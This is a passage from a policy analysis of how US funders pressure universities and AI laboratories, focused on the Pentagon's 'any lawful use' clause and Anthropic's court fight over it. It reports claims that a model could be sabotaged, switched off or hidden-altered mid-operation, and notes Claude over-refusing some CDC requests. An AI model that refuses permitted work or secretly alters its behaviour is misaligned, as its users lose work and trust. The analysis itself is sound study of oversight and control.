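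After the award, the officials' power comes mainly from the agreement's conditions, such as the tasks, the reports C must file and the payment dates. Under a fixed-amount agreement, the agency usually pays as it accepts each piece of work, so officials who want something else can be slow to accept it. They can also propose changing the tasks so that C stops keeping the records.

Declining to renew an agreement draws less attention. C's agreement lasts a year, so officials can end the funding by letting it expire, which gives C's lawyers little to challenge. Officials may also deliberately not disclose that they are withholding money. *Memorandum and Order* (Burroughs, 2025), a federal judge's ruling in Harvard University's lawsuit over its research money, cites reports about the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. In April 2025, a director there reportedly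 told colleagues to hold off on awards to Harvard, Columbia, Brown, Northwestern and Cornell, and not to tell the universities whether or why the funds were frozen.

The agency can also end an agreement early. The government can usually terminate a procurement contract "for convenience", which means because it no longer wants the work, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor recovers the cost of the work it has done and of winding up, but not the profit it expected. Grants have had a narrower clause, which lets an agency end an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", to the extent the law allows. The Trump administration has used this clause to cancel grants that do not match priorities it adopted after the grants were awarded. A federal judge in Massachusetts declared in 2026 that the clause does not allow this (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Want Grant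 Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*). The government appealed, and on 3 November the judge refused to suspend her decision during the appeal (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*). The parties to an other transaction agreement write their own termination terms.

Suspension and debarment reach further, because they exclude an organisation from new federal contracts and grants across the government. A suspension lasts while officials investigate, and a debarment usually lasts up to three years. Officials are supposed to use both to protect the government from dishonest or unreliable suppliers, not to punish anyone, and they must let the organisation respond. The threat is still serious for C, which could otherwise seek funding from another agency. In September 2025, a few weeks after Harvard won its case, the Department of Health and Human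 Services referred the university for possible suspension and debarment.

Finally, the government can become a part-owner. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, lists Pentagon stakes of 15 per cent in the rare-earths company MP Materials, 10 per cent in Trilogy Metals and 40 per cent in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. He argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for them and that the likely ones are inadequate. By June 2026, the administration had taken or announced stakes in more than 20 companies through several agencies, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes such intervention.

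The chipmaker Intel is the most relevant example for a programme of awards. Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* explains that the government took 9.9 per cent of the company in exchange for money it had already awarded: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a defence programme. A funder that has not yet paid can apparently change the terms and ask for shares, and a laboratory short of cash would find it hard to refuse.

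A stake does not always bring much control. The government agreed to take no seat on Intel's board and to vote with the board on most matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* also gives a reason for such investments: private investors may neglect supplies the country needs, such as rare-earth magnets. But ownership can distort a funder's choice among developers. Washington Technology's *Federal equity investments raise troubling questions about picking winners and losers* (2026) points out that the government now has a financial incentive to give contracts to companies it partly owns. If the agency owned a tenth of laboratory D, laboratories B and C would be competing against their own funder's investment.

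A Senate draft of the annual defence policy bill could soon give the practice firmer legal support. It would let a Pentagon lending office buy stakes in companies critical to national security, with an oversight board and briefings, according to Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The full Senate had not passed the bill by late October 2026.

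### Measuring dependence

How much a performer would suffer from losing the money depends on its size and on how long it would take to find more. A simple measure multiplies the two:

dependence = *f* × *T*

Here *f* is the share of the performer's income that the funder controls, and *T* is the number of months the performer would need to replace it. If the funder withdrew, the performer would lose the equivalent of *f* × *T* months of its total income before it replaced the money. If that loss exceeds its reserves, also measured in months of income, the performer must make cuts or close.

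OpenAI's Pentagon award has a ceiling of $200 million. In September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, an unaudited figure that projects current sales over a year. Even if the Pentagon paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would be about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue, or about one day's worth. An August report had put the revenue at a little over $40 billion, which would make the award equal to about two days' revenue. The department had committed $2 million by March 2026, which is about fifteen minutes of revenue at the $70 billion estimate.

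Harvard received about $686 million in federal research money in its 2024 financial year, or about 11 per cent of its $6.5 billion operating revenue, according to its audited accounts. If Harvard lost this funding and took three years to replace it, the total loss would equal almost four months' income. Its endowment is worth several years' income, although donors have restricted how Harvard can spend much of it.

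Laboratory C gets nine-tenths of its income from the agency. If the agency stopped funding it and it needed 18 months to find other backers, it would lose about 16 months' income. With six months' income in the bank and no spending cuts, it would run out of money in less than seven months.

| Performer | Share of income | Months to replace (assumed) | Income lost | Quality of the income figures |
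|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.3% | 12 | About 1 day | Unaudited, unnamed sources |
| Harvard | 11% | 36 | About 4 months | Audited |
| Laboratory C | 90% | 18 | About 16 months | Invented |

A project can depend on government money much more than its institution does on average. One Harvard researcher told the court that the only long-term alternative to federal money was emergency philanthropy, which was "exceedingly unlikely", and that a team in Peru would soon have to be let go. The researcher's project depended on the government about as heavily as laboratory C does.

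Grants from different agencies count as money from one funder if one person can direct them all. For federal agencies, that person is the president. In April 2025, Harvard had grants from about a dozen federal departments and agencies, and its funding would have looked well diversified if each were counted separately. But the administration set up a task force with members from several agencies, and the agencies acted within days of one another.

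The government may still have considerable power over a company with a low score, because the score measures only income. The government can harm a company that barely needs its money, as it did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### What a funder may not demand

Nobody has a constitutional right to a federal grant, but the Supreme Court has held since the 1970s that the government may not refuse a benefit for a reason that infringes free speech. This rule is part of the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Three later cases show how far the doctrine protects a funded developer.

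In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that barred clinics from counselling patients about abortion within federally funded family planning projects. It reasoned that the government was only deciding what its money would pay for. The clinics could still give the advice through separate activities that they funded themselves.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), by contrast, the Court struck down a funding condition by six votes to two. Congress had required organisations that took its money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some feared would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court reasoned that an organisation that had adopted the policy could not then contradict it when spending its own money, so the condition also controlled what it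 said outside the funded programme. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted that it is not always clear whether a condition defines a programme or controls speech outside it, since the government can define a programme broadly enough to include almost anything. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought that the government could reasonably choose partners who shared its aims.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) gives the government more room to attach conditions to funding. Under a federal law, a university could lose money from several departments if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. Law schools objected because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. The Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that Congress could have directly ordered the schools to admit recruiters, so it could also make this a condition of funding. The law governed what the schools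 did, and they remained free to criticise the military.

Suppose the agency pays university laboratory E to build a model that detects malicious software. For that project, the agency can set the goals, require detailed records and forbid E to spend the money on anything else. It cannot make E's director publicly endorse the president's AI policy, or demand that privately funded researchers elsewhere in the university stop criticising the policy. But the government might be able to make the university open its other AI projects to inspectors as a condition of funding, if Congress could have required this directly.

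The doctrine is therefore a weak defence against the kind of order a faction might give. Refusing to hand over a model without records of its use is mainly conduct, and the agency would argue that the model was part of the funded work. C would have a better chance relying on the terms of its agreement, a law on government records or a claim that the agency had exceeded its powers.

Companies may also have less protection than universities, because an AI company selling a product to the Pentagon looks more like an ordinary contractor. In the Harvard case, the government argued that a grant recipient is a contractor, whose speech rights a judge must weigh against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. Burroughs declined to treat a research university this way, partly because academic freedom was at stake, but added that Harvard would win even under the government's test.

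### Universities under pressure since 2025

The best test of how much leverage a funder has over many recipients is the Trump administration's campaign against research universities. The universities had separate boards and endowments, the government was the largest funder of their research, and it made similar demands of several of them within a few months.

The government began with Columbia University. On 3 March 2025, three agencies announced a review of the university's federal funding, according to AAUP's *Plaintiffs Statement of Material Facts* (2025), a court filing by a national association of professors. Four days later, the government cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts, accusing Columbia of tolerating antisemitic harassment. Columbia accepted many of the government's demands on 21 March, but the government did not agree to restore most of the money until July.

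At the end of March, the task force turned to Harvard and began reviewing more than $8.7 billion in funding. Over the next two weeks, it demanded changes to Harvard's governance, hiring, admissions and teaching. The government would decide whether Harvard had complied, with audits until at least the end of 2028. Officials also sent Harvard's lawyers a "menu" of further demands, including a first claim on all Harvard's assets as security against future disobedience. Harvard refused on 14 April, and within hours the task force froze $2.2 billion in grants.

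Harvard sued a week later, while several other universities negotiated. At least five universities whose money the government had frozen or cancelled had settled by the end of November 2025. The table lists the unaudited sums that officials or the universities announced.

| University | Money affected | Agreement (2025) | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | $175 million | 1 July | No payment; barred transgender women from women's teams |
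| Columbia | $400 million | 23 July | $200 million to the government and $21 million for employees' discrimination claims; outside monitor |
| Brown | $510 million | 30 July | $50 million over ten years to job-training groups in Rhode Island; admissions data |
| Cornell | More than $250 million restored | 7 November | $30 million to the government and $30 million for farm research; admissions data |
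| Northwestern | $790 million | 28 November | $75 million to the government; ended an agreement with student protesters |

Harvard won its case in September 2025, when Burroughs found that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. Only one of the ten terms in the main letter of demands concerned antisemitism, and officials had learned nothing new about antisemitism at Harvard between announcing their review and freezing the money. The government had also skipped steps that civil rights law requires before cutting off funds over discrimination, including a hearing and a report to Congress. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump administration appeals ruling in Harvard University case* reports that her final judgment in October barred the government from withholding future money in retaliation. The order therefore covers quiet refusals to fund as well as open cancellations, though Harvard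 would still have to prove that the motive was retaliation.

The ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, and payments have resumed, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026). The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer argued that Harvard was really complaining about broken contracts, and that only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, could decide that dispute. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation, not a refund. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reported that the panel seemed sceptical of the government, but there was no sign of a decision by 20 November.

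Whether a small performer survives could depend on which court hears its case. The Court of Federal Claims mainly awards money, often long after the event, and would not normally order an agency to resume a grant. C might close before it won there. Harvard could get an immediate remedy largely because it had a strong free-speech claim. Even Burroughs held, in the professors' parallel case, that she had no power to decide whether the termination letters were arbitrary (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Judgment*, 2025).

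Harvard could also afford to fight. Its legal costs for all purposes reached $126.6 million in a year, according to *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court*, a report by the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Winning did not end the dispute, and the Justice Department sued the university twice more in early 2026. Judges dismissed both suits, but the government appealed one and may refile the other, a demand for admissions records described in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle* (Rahman, 2026).

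Staff can sometimes resist a funder when their employer does not. Researchers at the University of California sued over their own grants after the government cancelled more than $900 million across the university in the first seven months of 2025. Agencies had searched applications for words such as "diversity" and caught a study of leaf diversity and aquatic insects, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). Judges restored almost all the grants. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which left the researchers' victory in place without endorsing its reasoning. Another appeals court has ruled for the government on the same executive orders, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). But a New York judge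 found that professors at Columbia had no standing to sue over their university's money.

### Whether the universities gave way together

In October 2025, the administration offered nine universities favourable treatment in federal funding if they signed a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". Universities that signed would have to freeze tuition fees for five years, limit the number of international students and change departments that officials considered hostile to conservative ideas.

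No university had signed by 20 October, the government's deadline for comments. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the first to refuse, on 10 October, and its president said that scientific merit alone should decide research funding. Brown, Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California, Virginia, Dartmouth and Arizona had also declined by the deadline. Vanderbilt had offered comments without accepting or refusing, and the University of Texas at Austin had announced no decision.

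Brown and Pennsylvania refused the compact even though both had settled in July. Two differences may explain why. The settlements offered the universities a way to recover money they had already lost, whereas refusing the compact brought no immediate loss. The compact also went to all nine universities at once and in public, so each could see what the others did, while the settlements were negotiated separately and mostly in private. Virginia likewise declined the compact on 17 October, but on 22 October it signed a narrower agreement with the Justice Department in exchange for a pause in investigations.

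The universities that settled did not decide independently, although each negotiated alone and almost five months passed between the first agreement and the last. The same administration was threatening all of them, and Education Secretary Linda McMahon called Columbia's reforms a roadmap for other elite universities. Any university still deciding could also hear President Trump contrast Columbia, which was "working with us", with Harvard, which he said lost another $250 million every time it fought.

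This pattern is closest to the earlier case in which a shared threat makes obedience more likely but not certain. It contradicts the strongest version of the argument against distributed programmes, since universities responded differently to the same funder's threat. It is less reassuring about orders that only a few performers need to obey, because the administration obtained money, data and policy changes from several universities while Harvard was still in court.

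One refusal may also lead to others. Six universities declined the compact within ten days of MIT's refusal, although each might have done so anyway. A lawyer for the California researchers expects their victory to persuade judges in similar cases, even where it does not bind them. But such rulings would come too late for universities that have already signed, and a laboratory like C might not last long enough to benefit from someone else's lawsuit.

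AI companies with many other customers might resist a funder's control more easily than universities. Laboratories C and D would be worse off than any of these universities, because they have no endowment, no tuition fees and no centuries-old reputation to attract donors.

### A single rule for every federal grant

Many of the administration's losses came from its failure to follow existing rules, and it has since tried to change those rules. On 29 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and about 40 agencies proposed a rewrite of the government's common rules for grants. These have formally been guidance, which each agency adopts through its own regulations. The proposal would make them binding, and later OMB changes would take effect across the government on a single date, according to National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions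 to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026).

The proposal would strengthen several powers that officials could use to influence laboratory C. According to Mondaq's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026), senior political appointees would check discretionary grants against the president's priorities before approving them, and agencies could suspend any award for up to 90 days if they thought it in their interest. Agencies could also terminate discretionary awards in their interest, so far as the law permits. Grants would then work more like procurement contracts, and a multi-year grant would offer less security than its length suggests. Mackie notes in *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules* (2026) that block grants, formula grants and disaster recovery grants would be exempt from the wider termination power.

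OMB says the changes would improve accountability and reduce paperwork. An elected president has a legitimate interest in how agencies spend public money, and the constitutional limits on conditions would remain. But 90 days without payments could close a small laboratory before a judge ruled. The rules would apply to university laboratories E and F if they had grants, but generally not to companies with procurement contracts or prototype agreements.

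Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that the proposal drew almost half a million responses. Congress passed a temporary funding law before OMB could finish the rule. The law, which the president signed on 2 September, bars OMB from issuing the rule or anything substantially similar until 11 December. Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Because those votes were for keeping the whole government open, they do not show how many members cared about grants.

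As of 16 November, Congress had not decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026). Even an extension might leave gaps. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by a biologists' association that opposes the rule, says that the National Science Foundation removed from its draft policy provisions that rested solely on the proposal, but that other agencies are still writing parts of the rule into theirs. The association therefore wants Congress to cover the agencies as well as OMB.

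## How one directive reaches every performer, and what happened when Anthropic refused

A funder can press all its performers at once by writing its demands into the terms on which it buys from them, rather than pressing them one at a time, as officials did with the universities that settled. The Pentagon did this to AI companies in January 2026, and Anthropic refused. The two lawsuits that followed put emails, internal memorandums and sworn statements on the public record, so this refusal is much easier to study than one made in private.

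### One clause for every AI contract

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum on the department's AI strategy that told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". A supplier that accepts the provision lets the Pentagon use its model for anything the law permits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the instruction and gives the fullest public account of the dispute.

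Hegseth also wrote that the department needed models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), an early ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. A usage policy lists what a customer promises not to do with a model. The previous summer, OpenAI had announced that every use under its Pentagon award would have to comply with the company's own usage policies.

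Hegseth did not have to persuade any company himself, because the officials who draft the department's contracts add the provision when a supplier next wants an award, an extension or a change to its tasks. A company can usually hold the government to a signed agreement. But the four agreements of 2025 were short, and the department had committed only about 1 per cent of the advertised money, so insisting on the old terms would have protected very little. The provision can also affect developers without a Pentagon contract, because a software company that builds a military product on someone else's model needs the developer's permission for whatever the Pentagon wants to do with it.

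The programme's director could send the same clause to all six laboratories in an afternoon. Each laboratory's lawyers would treat it as a question about their own contract, without knowing what the other five had decided.

The word "lawful" protects against plainly illegal orders. But the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and the law may not cover something that has only just become possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument about surveillance. He thought AI could do things with information about Americans that existing law had not been written to address. A faction that controlled the department's lawyers would have considerable freedom under such a clause. But a supplier's usage policy is a private rule, written by a company that nobody elected.

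### Two limits and an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

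These limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. The limits did not worry the department at first, since it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic was already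 resisting the department's demand when Hegseth's January memorandum made it a rule for all suppliers.

The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with the company. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

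The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted.

### From one supplier to the whole government

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

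The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed on or soon after that Monday.

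Lin later sorted the agencies that Anthropic had sued into three groups based on the record. Nine, including the Pentagon, had issued final orders against the company. Another five had taken steps that might have been temporary. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against the remaining four, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration.

A single social media post led most of these agencies to turn away from Anthropic, including two commissions that Congress set up to be partly independent of the president. By contrast, when the administration cut the universities' grants, a task force had to coordinate the agencies.

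Hegseth's ban on commercial activity went further because it concerned private companies' dealings with one another. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it, but an order with no legal basis can still work for a while if the people who receive it believe that its sender can punish them. Lin pointed out in her ruling that the Pentagon could still have enforced the ban by quietly giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it. Law firms advised clients to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency.

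### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, invoking two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier that might compromise its information systems, but their differences turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Effect on Anthropic | No supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | No Pentagon contracts, or subcontracts for Pentagon work |
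| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld (25 September) |
| Position on 20 November | Permanent injunction against it | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first law until she could decide the case. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

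The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law, without deciding whether it was legal. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, but they saw this as a fairly contained financial risk to one company. They gave more weight to the burden of making the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. For the next few months, therefore, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, but the rest of the government could not enforce the president's ban.

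In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. Officials had also skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. For example, the department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that Lin then issued a permanent injunction.

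Lin did not accept Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to give such an order at all, holding that the company had not shown he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. His order failed because of its motive and because the company got no hearing. Lin contrasted it with an earlier executive order that a higher court had allowed, partly because the hostile remarks were in a sheet of talking points and not in the order itself. A president who gave a neutral reason and did not publicly criticize the company might therefore be able to send every agency the same instruction lawfully.

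The Pentagon said on 3 September that the designation still stood, which was true of the one under the second law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not dispute Lin's reading that the first law requires a bad motive. But they thought the second law did not, so the risk that Claude might prove unreliable in an operation was enough to justify the designation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malicious intent. The majority also excused the lack of notice, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

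Anthropic won one case and lost the other, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". A government with several overlapping powers needs only one of them to succeed against a performer, like a faction that needs only one of six laboratories to obey. In practice, the effect is narrower than Hegseth's original ban. Mondaq says contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

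On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

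### Who decides what a military model may do

The government argues that voters choose the president, the president commands the armed forces, and a software supplier should have no veto over the forces' lawful actions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that follows when the supplier of a critical system keeps some control over how the military lawfully uses it.

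There is some evidence for this concern. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's executives told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to call the company during an attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the D.C. Circuit's majority thought such incidents made it reasonable to worry about a refusal in combat.

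Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another. The disagreement was about whether the government could also label Anthropic a security risk, drive it out of other agencies and frighten off its private customers.

Lin thought the government had done this to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained of "arrogance" in his post. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin doubted that Michael would have been about to sign a contract with Anthropic if he really expected it to sabotage American weapons.

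The government's explanation also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it cannot access a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers pose the same risk, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

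The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin instead thought the negotiations showed that officials were pursuing a deal in private while making an example of the company in public. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted something close to the government's first argument, holding that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its views on AI safety.

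Lin's account better explains the insults and the rushed paperwork. But the D.C. Circuit's account is more worrying for a performer that wants to be able to refuse its funder, because under it a laboratory can lose its place for turning down a clause politely and in private. In Lin's court, a laboratory that refuses in public has a free-speech claim that a silent one lacks, so laboratory C's lawyers might have to advise it to object as publicly as possible.

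The appeals court's reasoning may also weaken a technical safeguard, which is training a model to refuse certain requests. This is one of the few protections that might still work after the model moves to the agency's network. According to Mondaq, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards. On that view, a model that would refuse to help with a coup might count as a supply chain risk because it might refuse other things too. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's words from Anthropic's petition, that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The case concerned military reliability, and a later court might not extend it so far. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026),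 by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, already objects that the ruling leaves every contractor less certain of what counts as a risk.

### What Anthropic lost and kept

By April, the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun to remove Claude from its systems. The government's lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the lawyers meant contracts with other agencies. Lin thought any business the company had kept was due to her injunction.

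Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, citing one unnamed person. At that rate, the Pentagon's whole $200 million award would equal about one day's revenue, so the company hardly needed the Pentagon for income.

But the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate at least half, and possibly all, of its sales to defence contractors and similar customers. Even $2 billion would be ten times the award's ceiling. The company had an interest in the forecast, though the government offered no evidence against it. The forecast also assumed that Hegseth's wider ban would take effect, whereas Amodei had said publicly in March that the formal designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected.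 The gap between the two statements roughly indicates how much more harm the government could do through other companies' contracts than through its own.

Anthropic also gained from refusing. Amodei told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had become the second most popular app in Apple's store. The D.C. Circuit cited this when it played down the financial harm. The company's revenue and valuation kept rising, according to material the government gave Lin, but she gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company at the time.

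The government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that the company called productive and constructive. According to news reports, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using the model, even though the NSA is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

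Anthropic therefore had independence of decision, thanks to its other customers, its lawyers, a favourable judge and a product that officials were reluctant to do without. Laboratory C might have been able to pay for lawyers, but it would have had to survive the month between the president's order and Lin's first injunction with almost no income. That injunction also did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from anyone.

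### What the other laboratories did

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI defended the deal as safer than Anthropic's. The agreement apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Both companies had an interest in their own version, and neither account shows what the contract allows the Pentagon to do.

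Less is clear about Google and xAI, the other two companies with agreements from 2025. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that neither had openly resisted, but he said it while trying to pressure Anthropic. Lin's ruling does not record what terms either company accepted. The January memorandum would have required the "any lawful use" provision in any new AI contract they signed with the Pentagon.

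Although OpenAI's management had taken the contract, employees of OpenAI and Google, both rivals of Anthropic, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations, including CCIA, also filed a brief in Anthropic's support.

After Anthropic refused the clause, the Pentagon could substitute another supplier, because it needed only one capable company to accept and three of the original four remained. The refusal kept Anthropic's model out of the two uses the company objected to, at least under any contract it would sign, but could not keep other companies' AI out of them.

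The refusal did slow the change. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude, and on 5 March its chief information officer told every part of the department to find and remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A delay that long might be a serious obstacle for a faction in a hurry. It would be shorter if the agency had kept a second model installed and ready, a normal precaution for any large customer and one reason to have several performers.

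A standard clause offers a way round the difficulty of getting every performer to obey an order. Suppose the director of the six-laboratory programme requires each laboratory to let the agency delete its records of use. Laboratory B refuses, so the director drops it and continues with the five that agreed. New laboratories must also accept the clause to join. After a few years, the programme might look unanimous because no laboratory that disagreed is still in it.

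Dropping a laboratory does not help if the order was to keep a secret the laboratory already knows. B could still tell a judge or a journalist, and would have less to lose than before. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made public much that would otherwise have stayed private, including Michael's emails and memorandum, because the government had to file its records in court. This supports the argument that separate organisations make misconduct more visible. But an excluded laboratory knows only what happened before it left, and Anthropic has no special way of finding out how the Pentagon now uses other companies' models.

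The dispute may also have changed how other laboratories will respond to the next directive. Lin observed that public punishment deters others, and she presumed that this one was aimed at other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In the earlier model, that fear is a shared cause that raises every laboratory's chance of obeying, though nobody can say by how much. Her rulings may have made some laboratories more willing to refuse, and the D.C. Circuit's decision probably had the opposite effect.

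### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

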